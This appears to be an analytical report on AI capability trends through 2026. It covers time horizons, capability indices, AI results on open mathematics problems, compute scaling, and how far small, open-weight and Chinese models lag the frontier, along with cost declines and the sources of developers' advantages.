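The last two models have the same ECI score, but one has twice the time horizon of the other. The two measures mostly rise together, though. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling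 every three and a half months. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, reached a time horizon of four hours at the stricter 80% level.

The time horizons of individual models are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from under two hours to more than twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that a plausible systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the trend.

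Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, so a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent progress more impressive. On METR's figures, the frontier time horizon took 19 months to rise from 5 minutes to 30, in the easy range, but only 13 months to rise from 30 minutes to almost five hours.

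Naam mainly argues that these tests exaggerate what models can do at work. Data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for faulty tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the index would predict. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the specific field could be up to ten times faster. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, as OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would imply. Staff may have handed over harder and vaguer tasks as the models improved, which would hold the figure down, but the data could also mean that progress on messy work is slower than progress on tests.

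METR's latest results show a similar contrast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which is easy to provide for coding and mathematics but hard for work like choosing a research direction. The strong evidence against a slowdown therefore comes from tasks whose results someone can check.

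### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. A model cannot have memorised answers that nobody knows, and the supply of problems does not run out as models improve because mathematicians keep posing new ones.

In August 2026, METR judged in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that this was hard to measure. Two results that autumn made the speedup much clearer. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. It comes with 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library have full confidence in it, according to Singal's *The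 Strange, Dark Tale*.

AI's mathematical ability improved quickly. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the headline news of mid-2025 was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model, a success rate of 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI classes 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The results include proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank highest in all of mathematics. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three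 proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of the company's public ChatGPT Pro service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. The gains therefore did not depend on enormous spending per problem.

These counts show that the frontier moved a long way, but they are a poor measure of its speed. If most open problems are slightly too hard for a model, it solves almost none of them, and a modest improvement may let it solve hundreds. The count could later fall because the easier problems are gone, even if models keep improving. Counts can also mislead because lists of open problems are sometimes out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a well-known website between January 2024 and August 2025,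 but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

### Diminishing returns and steady progress

The reports of late 2024 were partly right, because each extra unit of compute does bring less than the one before. Ho and colleagues describe the relation between capability C and training compute F as

C = k · ln F + b

where b rises as training methods improve. The gain from one more unit of compute, k/F, shrinks as F grows, but every doubling adds the same number of points, as in the earlier formula for reinforcement learning. From three families of Llama models, the researchers estimated a k equivalent to about 4 ECI points, so a fourfold increase adds about 5.5 points. The table shows what happens if a developer starts with one unit of compute and quadruples it every year with no change in method.

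| Year | Compute used | Compute added | Points gained | Points per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The index rises by the same amount each year, but the gain per unit of compute falls by three quarters annually. Better methods add further progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of their contribution is equivalent to 7 ECI points a year at constant compute, with a range of about 2 to 12.

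The move to reasoning models changed the training method more sharply than usual. Reinforcement learning began as a very small part of training, so developers could multiply it while adding little to total compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%. The next tenfold step, to 100 units, increases the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* predicts on these grounds that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute. Neither the ECI up to June 2026 nor METR's November update shows a slowdown yet, but the reasoning is sound unless developers find another method they can scale up with little extra compute.

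### What a slowdown would look like

Epoch AI extended its trend line for reasoning models to the end of 2026, with a 90% interval for the next record-setting model. If no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score, the record would have fallen below the interval in mid-September, about three months after it was set. A return to the old pace of 6 points a year would take about six months to detect. A few weeks of disappointing releases, or one model that falls short of its reputation, therefore cannot show whether progress is slowing.

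A real slowdown should also appear in several measures at once. Time horizons would take longer to double, and scores would level off on benchmarks where models still fail most of the tasks. If scores level off only near 100%, the benchmark has become too easy to measure further progress. In mathematics, new models would solve few problems that earlier models had attempted without success.

Slower growth in compute is the most obvious possible cause of a slowdown. In the example above, if compute were multiplied by 1.5 each year instead of by 4, it would add 1.6 points a year instead of 5.5. Better methods would still raise capability, though probably more slowly, since researchers need compute to test them. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a limit on compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress within 12 months. But it was not confident, and it had changed its mind about these limits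 several times during the investigation.

Companies could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown in frontier development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the idea, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose it. If companies delayed training, they would keep setting public records until they had released the models already finished, so the slowdown would appear in public scores months later. If they only delayed releases, public scores would flatten at once. Telling these cases apart requires scores for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says such scores are also needed to see the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

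## How far small, cheap and open models lag behind

Frontier models showed no clear slowdown in progress up to mid-2026, so other models had to improve just as fast to avoid falling further behind. Estimates of their lag range from six weeks to more than a year. Some of this variation reflects real differences between small models, open-weight models, cheap models and models from companies with less compute. The rest comes from which test is used and how "catching up" is defined.

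### Models that fit on one graphics card

In July 2025 the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model that scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, so the small model was about seven months behind. xAI's Grok 4 had the best frontier score that July, 87%, which was 13 percentage points above EXAONE's.

In August 2025, Epoch AI, which compiled these scores, averaged the time between straight trend lines for small and frontier models on each of four measures. It did this so that the estimated lag would not depend on two release dates.

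| Measure | Average lag of small models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (ratings from users' votes) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI put the overall lag of small open models at 6 to 12 months. It warned that their developers are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Small models were furthest behind on LM Arena, but they were also catching up there, improving by 125 rating points a year while frontier models improved by 80.

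The result also depends on which models fit on a graphics card. Epoch AI assumed about four bits per parameter and a text of 8,000 tokens. Text of that length takes up about 7 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which takes up about 16 gigabytes and, by the same arithmetic, leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. EXAONE 4.0 32B would then no longer fit without workarounds that make it slower or less accurate.

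A newer estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In February 2026 Alibaba released a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, and Epoch AI gives its hosted version a score of 144.9. The frontier had passed that score in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, about ten months earlier. The Qwen model scored 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader at the time. Its score is uncertain by several points, but a ten-month lag is within the 2025 range, so small models seem to have kept pace with the frontier without gaining on it.

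Qwen3.8 27B may have shortened the lag in August 2026, when it overtook one of the spring's two leading models on the Artificial Analysis index. But that index also gave the shortest lag in 2025, so the newer result may reflect how the index measures models more than progress in small ones.

### Open-weight models of any size

The best open-weight models, which are usually far too large to run on a home computer, have a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025 they trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months) and 7 ECI points. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

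For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, with a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The increase from the earlier estimate of 3.5 months is well within that estimate's uncertainty, so it does not show that open-weight models were falling further behind.

The 8-point gap and four-month lag for 2026 seem inconsistent, because the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points at its pace of 14 points a year. The main reason is Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random sets of scores from the real benchmark results and recalculates the index for each set. If the open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of these trials, it counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag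 rose to six months.

The measured lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a very large open-weight model, depends heavily on the rule used. K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on April 20, 2026. The frontier had passed that score on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so the strict rule gives a lag of five months. Suppose K2.6 beats every leader up to GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.2, in 10% of the trials, but beats the next leaders in only 2%. The lenient rule would then count from the next leaders' release on February 5, 2026, which gives a lag of two and a half months.

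The lenient rule is a reasonable way to measure how recent a frontier model has to be before it is clearly better. But it also gives a shorter lag when scores are less certain, even if the models are the same. Six months is the better estimate of how long a capability takes to reach downloadable models. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), so later lags may not be directly comparable.

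### Chinese models

Chinese companies generally have less compute than the leading American ones, so their lag is the closest available measure of how far developers with less compute are behind. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

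The average lag for Chinese models was twice the 3.5 months for open-weight models over almost the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because the two comparisons used different rules for treating models as equal. The Chinese comparison required scores within one point of each other, which is usually stricter than the open-weight comparison's rule that the difference not be statistically significant. The open-weight group also included Meta's Llama models, which for a time were ahead of anything from China.

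How far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lags behind the American frontier depends on the index used. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, based on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long texts or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The evidence supports the claim that K3 had caught up in coding, but not that it had caught up in general.

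### The falling price of a fixed score

For customers, a capability also spreads when its price falls, even if the model is large and closed. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The best-known price drop is much more extreme than the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025. OpenAI did not release o3 until April, so the date fits the smaller o3-mini. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question in mid-2026, a 725-fold fall in under 18 months.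 At a 13-fold yearly fall, the price would have dropped only about 40-fold over the same period.

Other estimates also vary by test and period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. The decline may also be slowing. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that in Roodman's data, costs fell by 66% a quarter at first but by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. On some tests, costs stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the AI data begin in 2023 and that the study extrapolated the earlier years, so comparisons with the long history of other technologies need care.

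Frontier developers also benefit from falling costs. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of its earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Both models are closed. Tabarrok argues that open-weight models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because those companies' own models also become cheaper at any given level of performance.

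The price of reaching a fixed score falls sharply each year, but *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Customers therefore save money if they are satisfied with last year's capability, but pay more each year if they always want the best model.

### Capability per parameter

Price is a poor guide to size, because companies can cut prices with better chips, better software or lower profits. Xiao and colleagues, a group based at Tsinghua University, measured size directly in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's density as

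density = N_eff / N

where N is its actual number of parameters and N_eff is the number that a model from a fixed reference family would need for the same benchmark performance. If a model with 3 billion parameters performs like a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2. Among open-weight models, the highest density had doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. If this continued, a model with 32 billion parameters would match today's 400-billion-parameter model in a year.

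Epoch AI's data on small models include some even faster examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. LG's EXAONE Deep reached about the same score in March with 7.8 billion parameters, and a model from the Chinese company Tencent did so in August with about 4 billion. The parameter count at that score fell almost eightfold in just over six months, compared with the roughly fourfold fall predicted by the densing law.

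But the Tencent model did not match the DeepSeek student in general. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, it scored 52% and the student scored 74%. A model's density therefore depends on the tests used to measure it, and developers can raise it by training for those tests. Factual knowledge is especially hard to fit into fewer parameters, so a measure based on reasoning problems will overstate how much smaller models have become at the same overall ability.

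Higher density also does not mean cheaper training, because part of the gain comes from using more compute to train a small model. Developers of open-weight models have increased training text per active parameter 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Recent models use about 20 times as much text per parameter as would make the best use of a training budget under an influential 2022 formula. The gain in density therefore helps people who run small models more than developers who can't afford long training runs.

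The trend cannot continue for long at this pace either. After three more years, the abilities of a 400-billion-parameter model would have to fit into about 200 million parameters, which can store far fewer facts. The law usefully describes rapid progress on a set of benchmarks, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will fit on a phone.

### Unfamiliar tests and longer tasks

Most of these lag estimates come from public benchmarks. A developer can prepare for a public benchmark by training on similar problems, and some of the questions may end up in the training text by accident. If this happens more with followers than with leaders, public benchmarks will make the followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too short.

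In the spring of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests can exaggerate the lag, because testers often keep the questions secret by running an open-weight model through an independent hosting company, and a faulty setup there can lower its score.

The private test WeirdML gives models unusual machine-learning problems to solve by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that open-weight models had still not matched o1 on it after 11 months, though several had roughly caught up with DeepSeek's best. Interconnects AI also describes open-weight models as very far behind on WeirdML and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. They are less reliable in long sessions, and users have to restart them more often. But the Interconnects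 article says they do unexpectedly well on many other obscure benchmarks, so preparation for famous tests cannot explain all of their progress.

Tests of agents are closer to the work people now use frontier models for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combines four benchmarks of software engineering, web research and office work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills on short, separate tasks and on longer exercises. Epoch AI has its own hacking index and a test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. All the results in the table are for open-weight models of any size.

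| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Hacking index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight models | About 7 months |

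Open-weight models therefore also follow within a year on agent tasks and on an unusual visual test, though the lag is mostly longer than four months. In AISI's results, the same model can be three months further behind on long exercises than on short ones, which fits the theoretical argument that small differences in reliability matter more over many steps.

The gap in hacking may be shrinking, since AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Still, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

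Cloutier and colleagues say that the time to catch up has halved in each era of language models. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the initial leader after the first reasoning models, and 4.8 or 6 months after the first reliable agents, a fall of 44% or 29%, which is less than the claimed half. The claim also rests on only three eras and on benchmarks that the team chose partly by taste. Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on their agent benchmarks, but the team still preferred Fable 5 for its daily work, citing Anthropic's better software around the model and the limits of benchmarks as a measure of real work.

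No comparable set of private or agent tests exists for small models. The estimate that they lag by 6 to 12 months is based on public benchmarks and users' votes. If their lag were longer on private tests by as much as it is for larger open-weight models, they would be more than a year behind on unfamiliar work. This is only a rough inference, but it makes the upper end of Epoch AI's range more plausible than the lower end.

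### Release dates, unreleased models and forecasts

Every four to six months, a new open-weight model restarts the debate about whether open models are catching up, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). The lag is smallest on the day such a model is released. If a model is five months behind at release and its successor comes out five months later, the lag grows to ten months in between and averages seven and a half. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over every day. scaling01 and Cloutier and colleagues measure it at release, so their figures are lower than a daily average would be.

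The distance in capability also jumps. Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 ECI points behind the best available model on the day Moonshot released it. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the distance grew to 7.8 points, although the lag in time had increased by only three days.

Counting an unreleased model can increase the distance to the frontier without changing the lag in time. When Kimi K2.6 came out, Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 estimates at 161. Including it would have increased the distance from 6.1 points to 9.4. The lag would have stayed the same, because other models had passed K2.6's level months earlier.

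The measured lag is too short if leaders hold models back for longer than followers do. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Fable 5, assuming the training finished in mid-February. Followers also take time to release their models, so the measured lag is too short only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about a month to the measured lag.

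The forward-looking lag equals the backward-looking one if both sides improve steadily at the same rate. It is longer if the leader has just made a large jump or is improving faster. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview 11 months after its April 2026 announcement (90% interval 8.7 to 14.4 months). At Moonshot's faster rate of improvement, it would take 8.6 months.

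Such forecasts depend heavily on the index. In scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which has a ceiling of 100 points, but never on the ECI. The forecasts also depend on the frontier continuing to advance in familiar ways. Cloutier and colleagues describe a history in which a leading company finds a new kind of training and stays ahead until others work out how to reproduce it. A trend fitted while followers are catching up cannot predict when the next such jump will come.

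## What sets the leading developers apart

A developer can stay ahead by training with more compute, by using techniques others don't know, or by keeping its best models to itself. Rivals with enough money can buy chips, and they can often work out a technique once they know it exists, but they can't learn from a model they can't access.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of technique. They collected training and test data for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight. They call a model small if it took little compute to train, regardless of how many parameters it has.

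### Four sources of performance

The researchers measure performance by a model's score y on MMLU-Pro, the broad multiple-choice exam, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. They then fit the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and c is training compute. The other terms separate the reasons one model may beat another.

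| Term | What it captures | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| β · log₁₀ c | Scaling, or the effect of more training compute | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 |
| δ | Shared progress, or techniques that spread to all developers | Worth 7.5 times the compute between the first and last periods |
| ν | "Secret sauce", or one company's advantage from its data, teacher models or engineering | Worth up to 61 times the compute |
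| ε | Everything specific to one model | Worth 41 times the compute between a company's models at the 10th and 90th percentiles |

The last three sizes come from converting a company advantage, ν, into the compute multiplier that has the same effect, 10^(ν/β). For Microsoft, ν is 1.407 and β is 0.789, so the multiplier is about 61.

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the differences in performance, company effects for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

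Compute matters far more for the best models. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. A 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3. Effects specific to the two models subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 was unusually efficient for a Meta model and GPT-4.5 was somewhat inefficient for an OpenAI one. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

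Technique matters more for reaching a modest score with less compute. The first model from a major developer to reach 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10^23.1 FLOP. The one that used the least compute was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Company techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. They see companies' own techniques as mainly a way to fit existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models.

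### Problems with counting compute

The 80–90% figure is a share of a model's total performance, so it depends on where the count of compute starts. The published coefficients give 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5 if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but would give about 52% and 81% if it started at 10²² FLOP.

The rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point, but it does depend on GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, then repeated the analysis without such estimates, which left DeepSeek's V3 as the best model. They recorded V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which would be correct if it had used all 671 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. It uses only 37 billion per token, which gives 10^24.5 FLOP. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, compute would then explain only about 0.5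 of the 1.8-point rise from Llama 2 to V3, rather than the study's 1.5. The same overcount probably explains why DeepSeek, known for training cheaply, ranks last in efficiency among the ten companies assessed individually.

Extra compute also seems to help large models less. Among the 61 models from major developers that took the most compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, compute would explain about two thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, a model from the same period, was stronger than GPT-4.5. The study leaves out ten reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. When they were included, progress at the top depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor.

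A check on hard mathematics problems gave a similar result, with compute explaining about three quarters of performance at the top. Compute was therefore probably the main reason models without reasoning improved up to early 2025. However, the 80–90% estimate is likely too high, and the result may not hold for the reasoning models that have led since.

The results for modest scores have a different problem, because the compute count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model, then distilling the original into the smaller version on 94 billion tokens. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the distillation. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 300 times as much. With that included, Minitron took nearly six times as much compute as Flan-UL2, rather than a fiftieth as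 much.

The 8,000-fold reduction implies a model trained with about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train 1 billion parameters on fewer than 3 billion tokens. A model could hardly reach the score from so little text alone, so its training probably relied on a larger model, unless the data contain a mistake. A developer who already has a suitable teacher model, or can download one, can benefit from these reductions, but they do not show that anyone could have reached the same score from scratch with so little compute.

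Training on the output of larger models may also explain much of the apparent efficiency advantage of some developers. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest estimated efficiency, both about 61 times that of small developers, and Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text that larger models wrote. The coefficients imply about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no advantage. The study therefore gives better evidence that some developers are skilled at making efficient models than that the leading companies have secret techniques.

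### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for training range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Frontier progress is how much better the leaders' models get with a given amount of compute because their methods improve. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, whatever the cause.

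The usual reference for pretraining is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and got a central estimate of a sixfold improvement a year for frontier models. Their range runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because they had to estimate the effect of compute from only three families of Llama models, which implied improvements of fourfold, fivefold and 20-fold a year.

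Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. That makes sense for measuring a developer's own methods. But followers can distill from any model they can access, so an estimate that excludes distillation omits one of their main ways of catching up.

Alibaba's models show how quickly a small model can catch up with a larger one. Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In April 2025, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, beat it on most tests with about a twelfth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 50-fold a year. However, Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train them. The newer model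 also reasons at length before answering, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets part of the saving in training.

The yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is converted from their 7.5-fold gain over roughly 19 months. The highest rate is the top of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed level |
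|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Techniques shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold |
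| Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | Catch-up from any source | 60-fold |

The highest rates probably exaggerate catch-up. Later developers can train for benchmarks that did not exist when the earlier model came out. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed, which would make the next one look like a breakthrough. But even a rate of 10- or 20-fold a year would let a follower with a fixed budget match older models much sooner than the estimates for pretraining imply. The follower could keep up that pace only while another developer kept reaching new levels first.

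### Techniques that work best at large scale

Averages over all models can also hide who benefits from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains from known innovations to two changes that help more as compute grows.

One change is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The team's LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as its transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch. The other change was the discovery in 2022 that developers should increase training text in step with parameters, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. The remaining innovations together give only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year. The three factors multiply to about 3,360.

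Small changes in the measurements can shift that total a lot, because the team extrapolated its trend far beyond the largest model it trained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes 6,930 for the same reconstruction, twice the figure in the current version. But the factor for methods that work equally well at every scale is 2.6 in both.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula

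C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose a follower has 10 units of compute, a leader has 1,000, and A is 100. The follower's capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and the leader's is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If someone publishes an improvement that doubles A, the leader's capability doubles to 200,000 and the follower's stays at 100. Both can read the paper, but only the leader has enough compute to benefit.

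Scale can also determine who discovers a technique. An idea may look unimportant in small experiments, or even make small models worse, and prove valuable only in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may also have focused on methods for large scales because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might put more effort into methods for small training runs.

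Other evidence on scale is inconclusive. The 2024 study of pretraining found that the benefit of scaling had changed negligibly over time. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for a change. Mertens and colleagues found that extra compute had become slightly more useful in later periods, but the change was well within statistical error. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence, but they cover only innovations up to 2023 and reveal little about reinforcement learning or better training data.

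Even if some training methods only help at large scale, other developers can still catch up quickly if they can learn from the results. A company with little compute may gain almost nothing from using a frontier training method itself, but it can still train its own model on text from a model built that way. Its progress then depends on whether it can get that text.

### Models that companies hold back

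On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities without human help, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software also got access (Fortune, 2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

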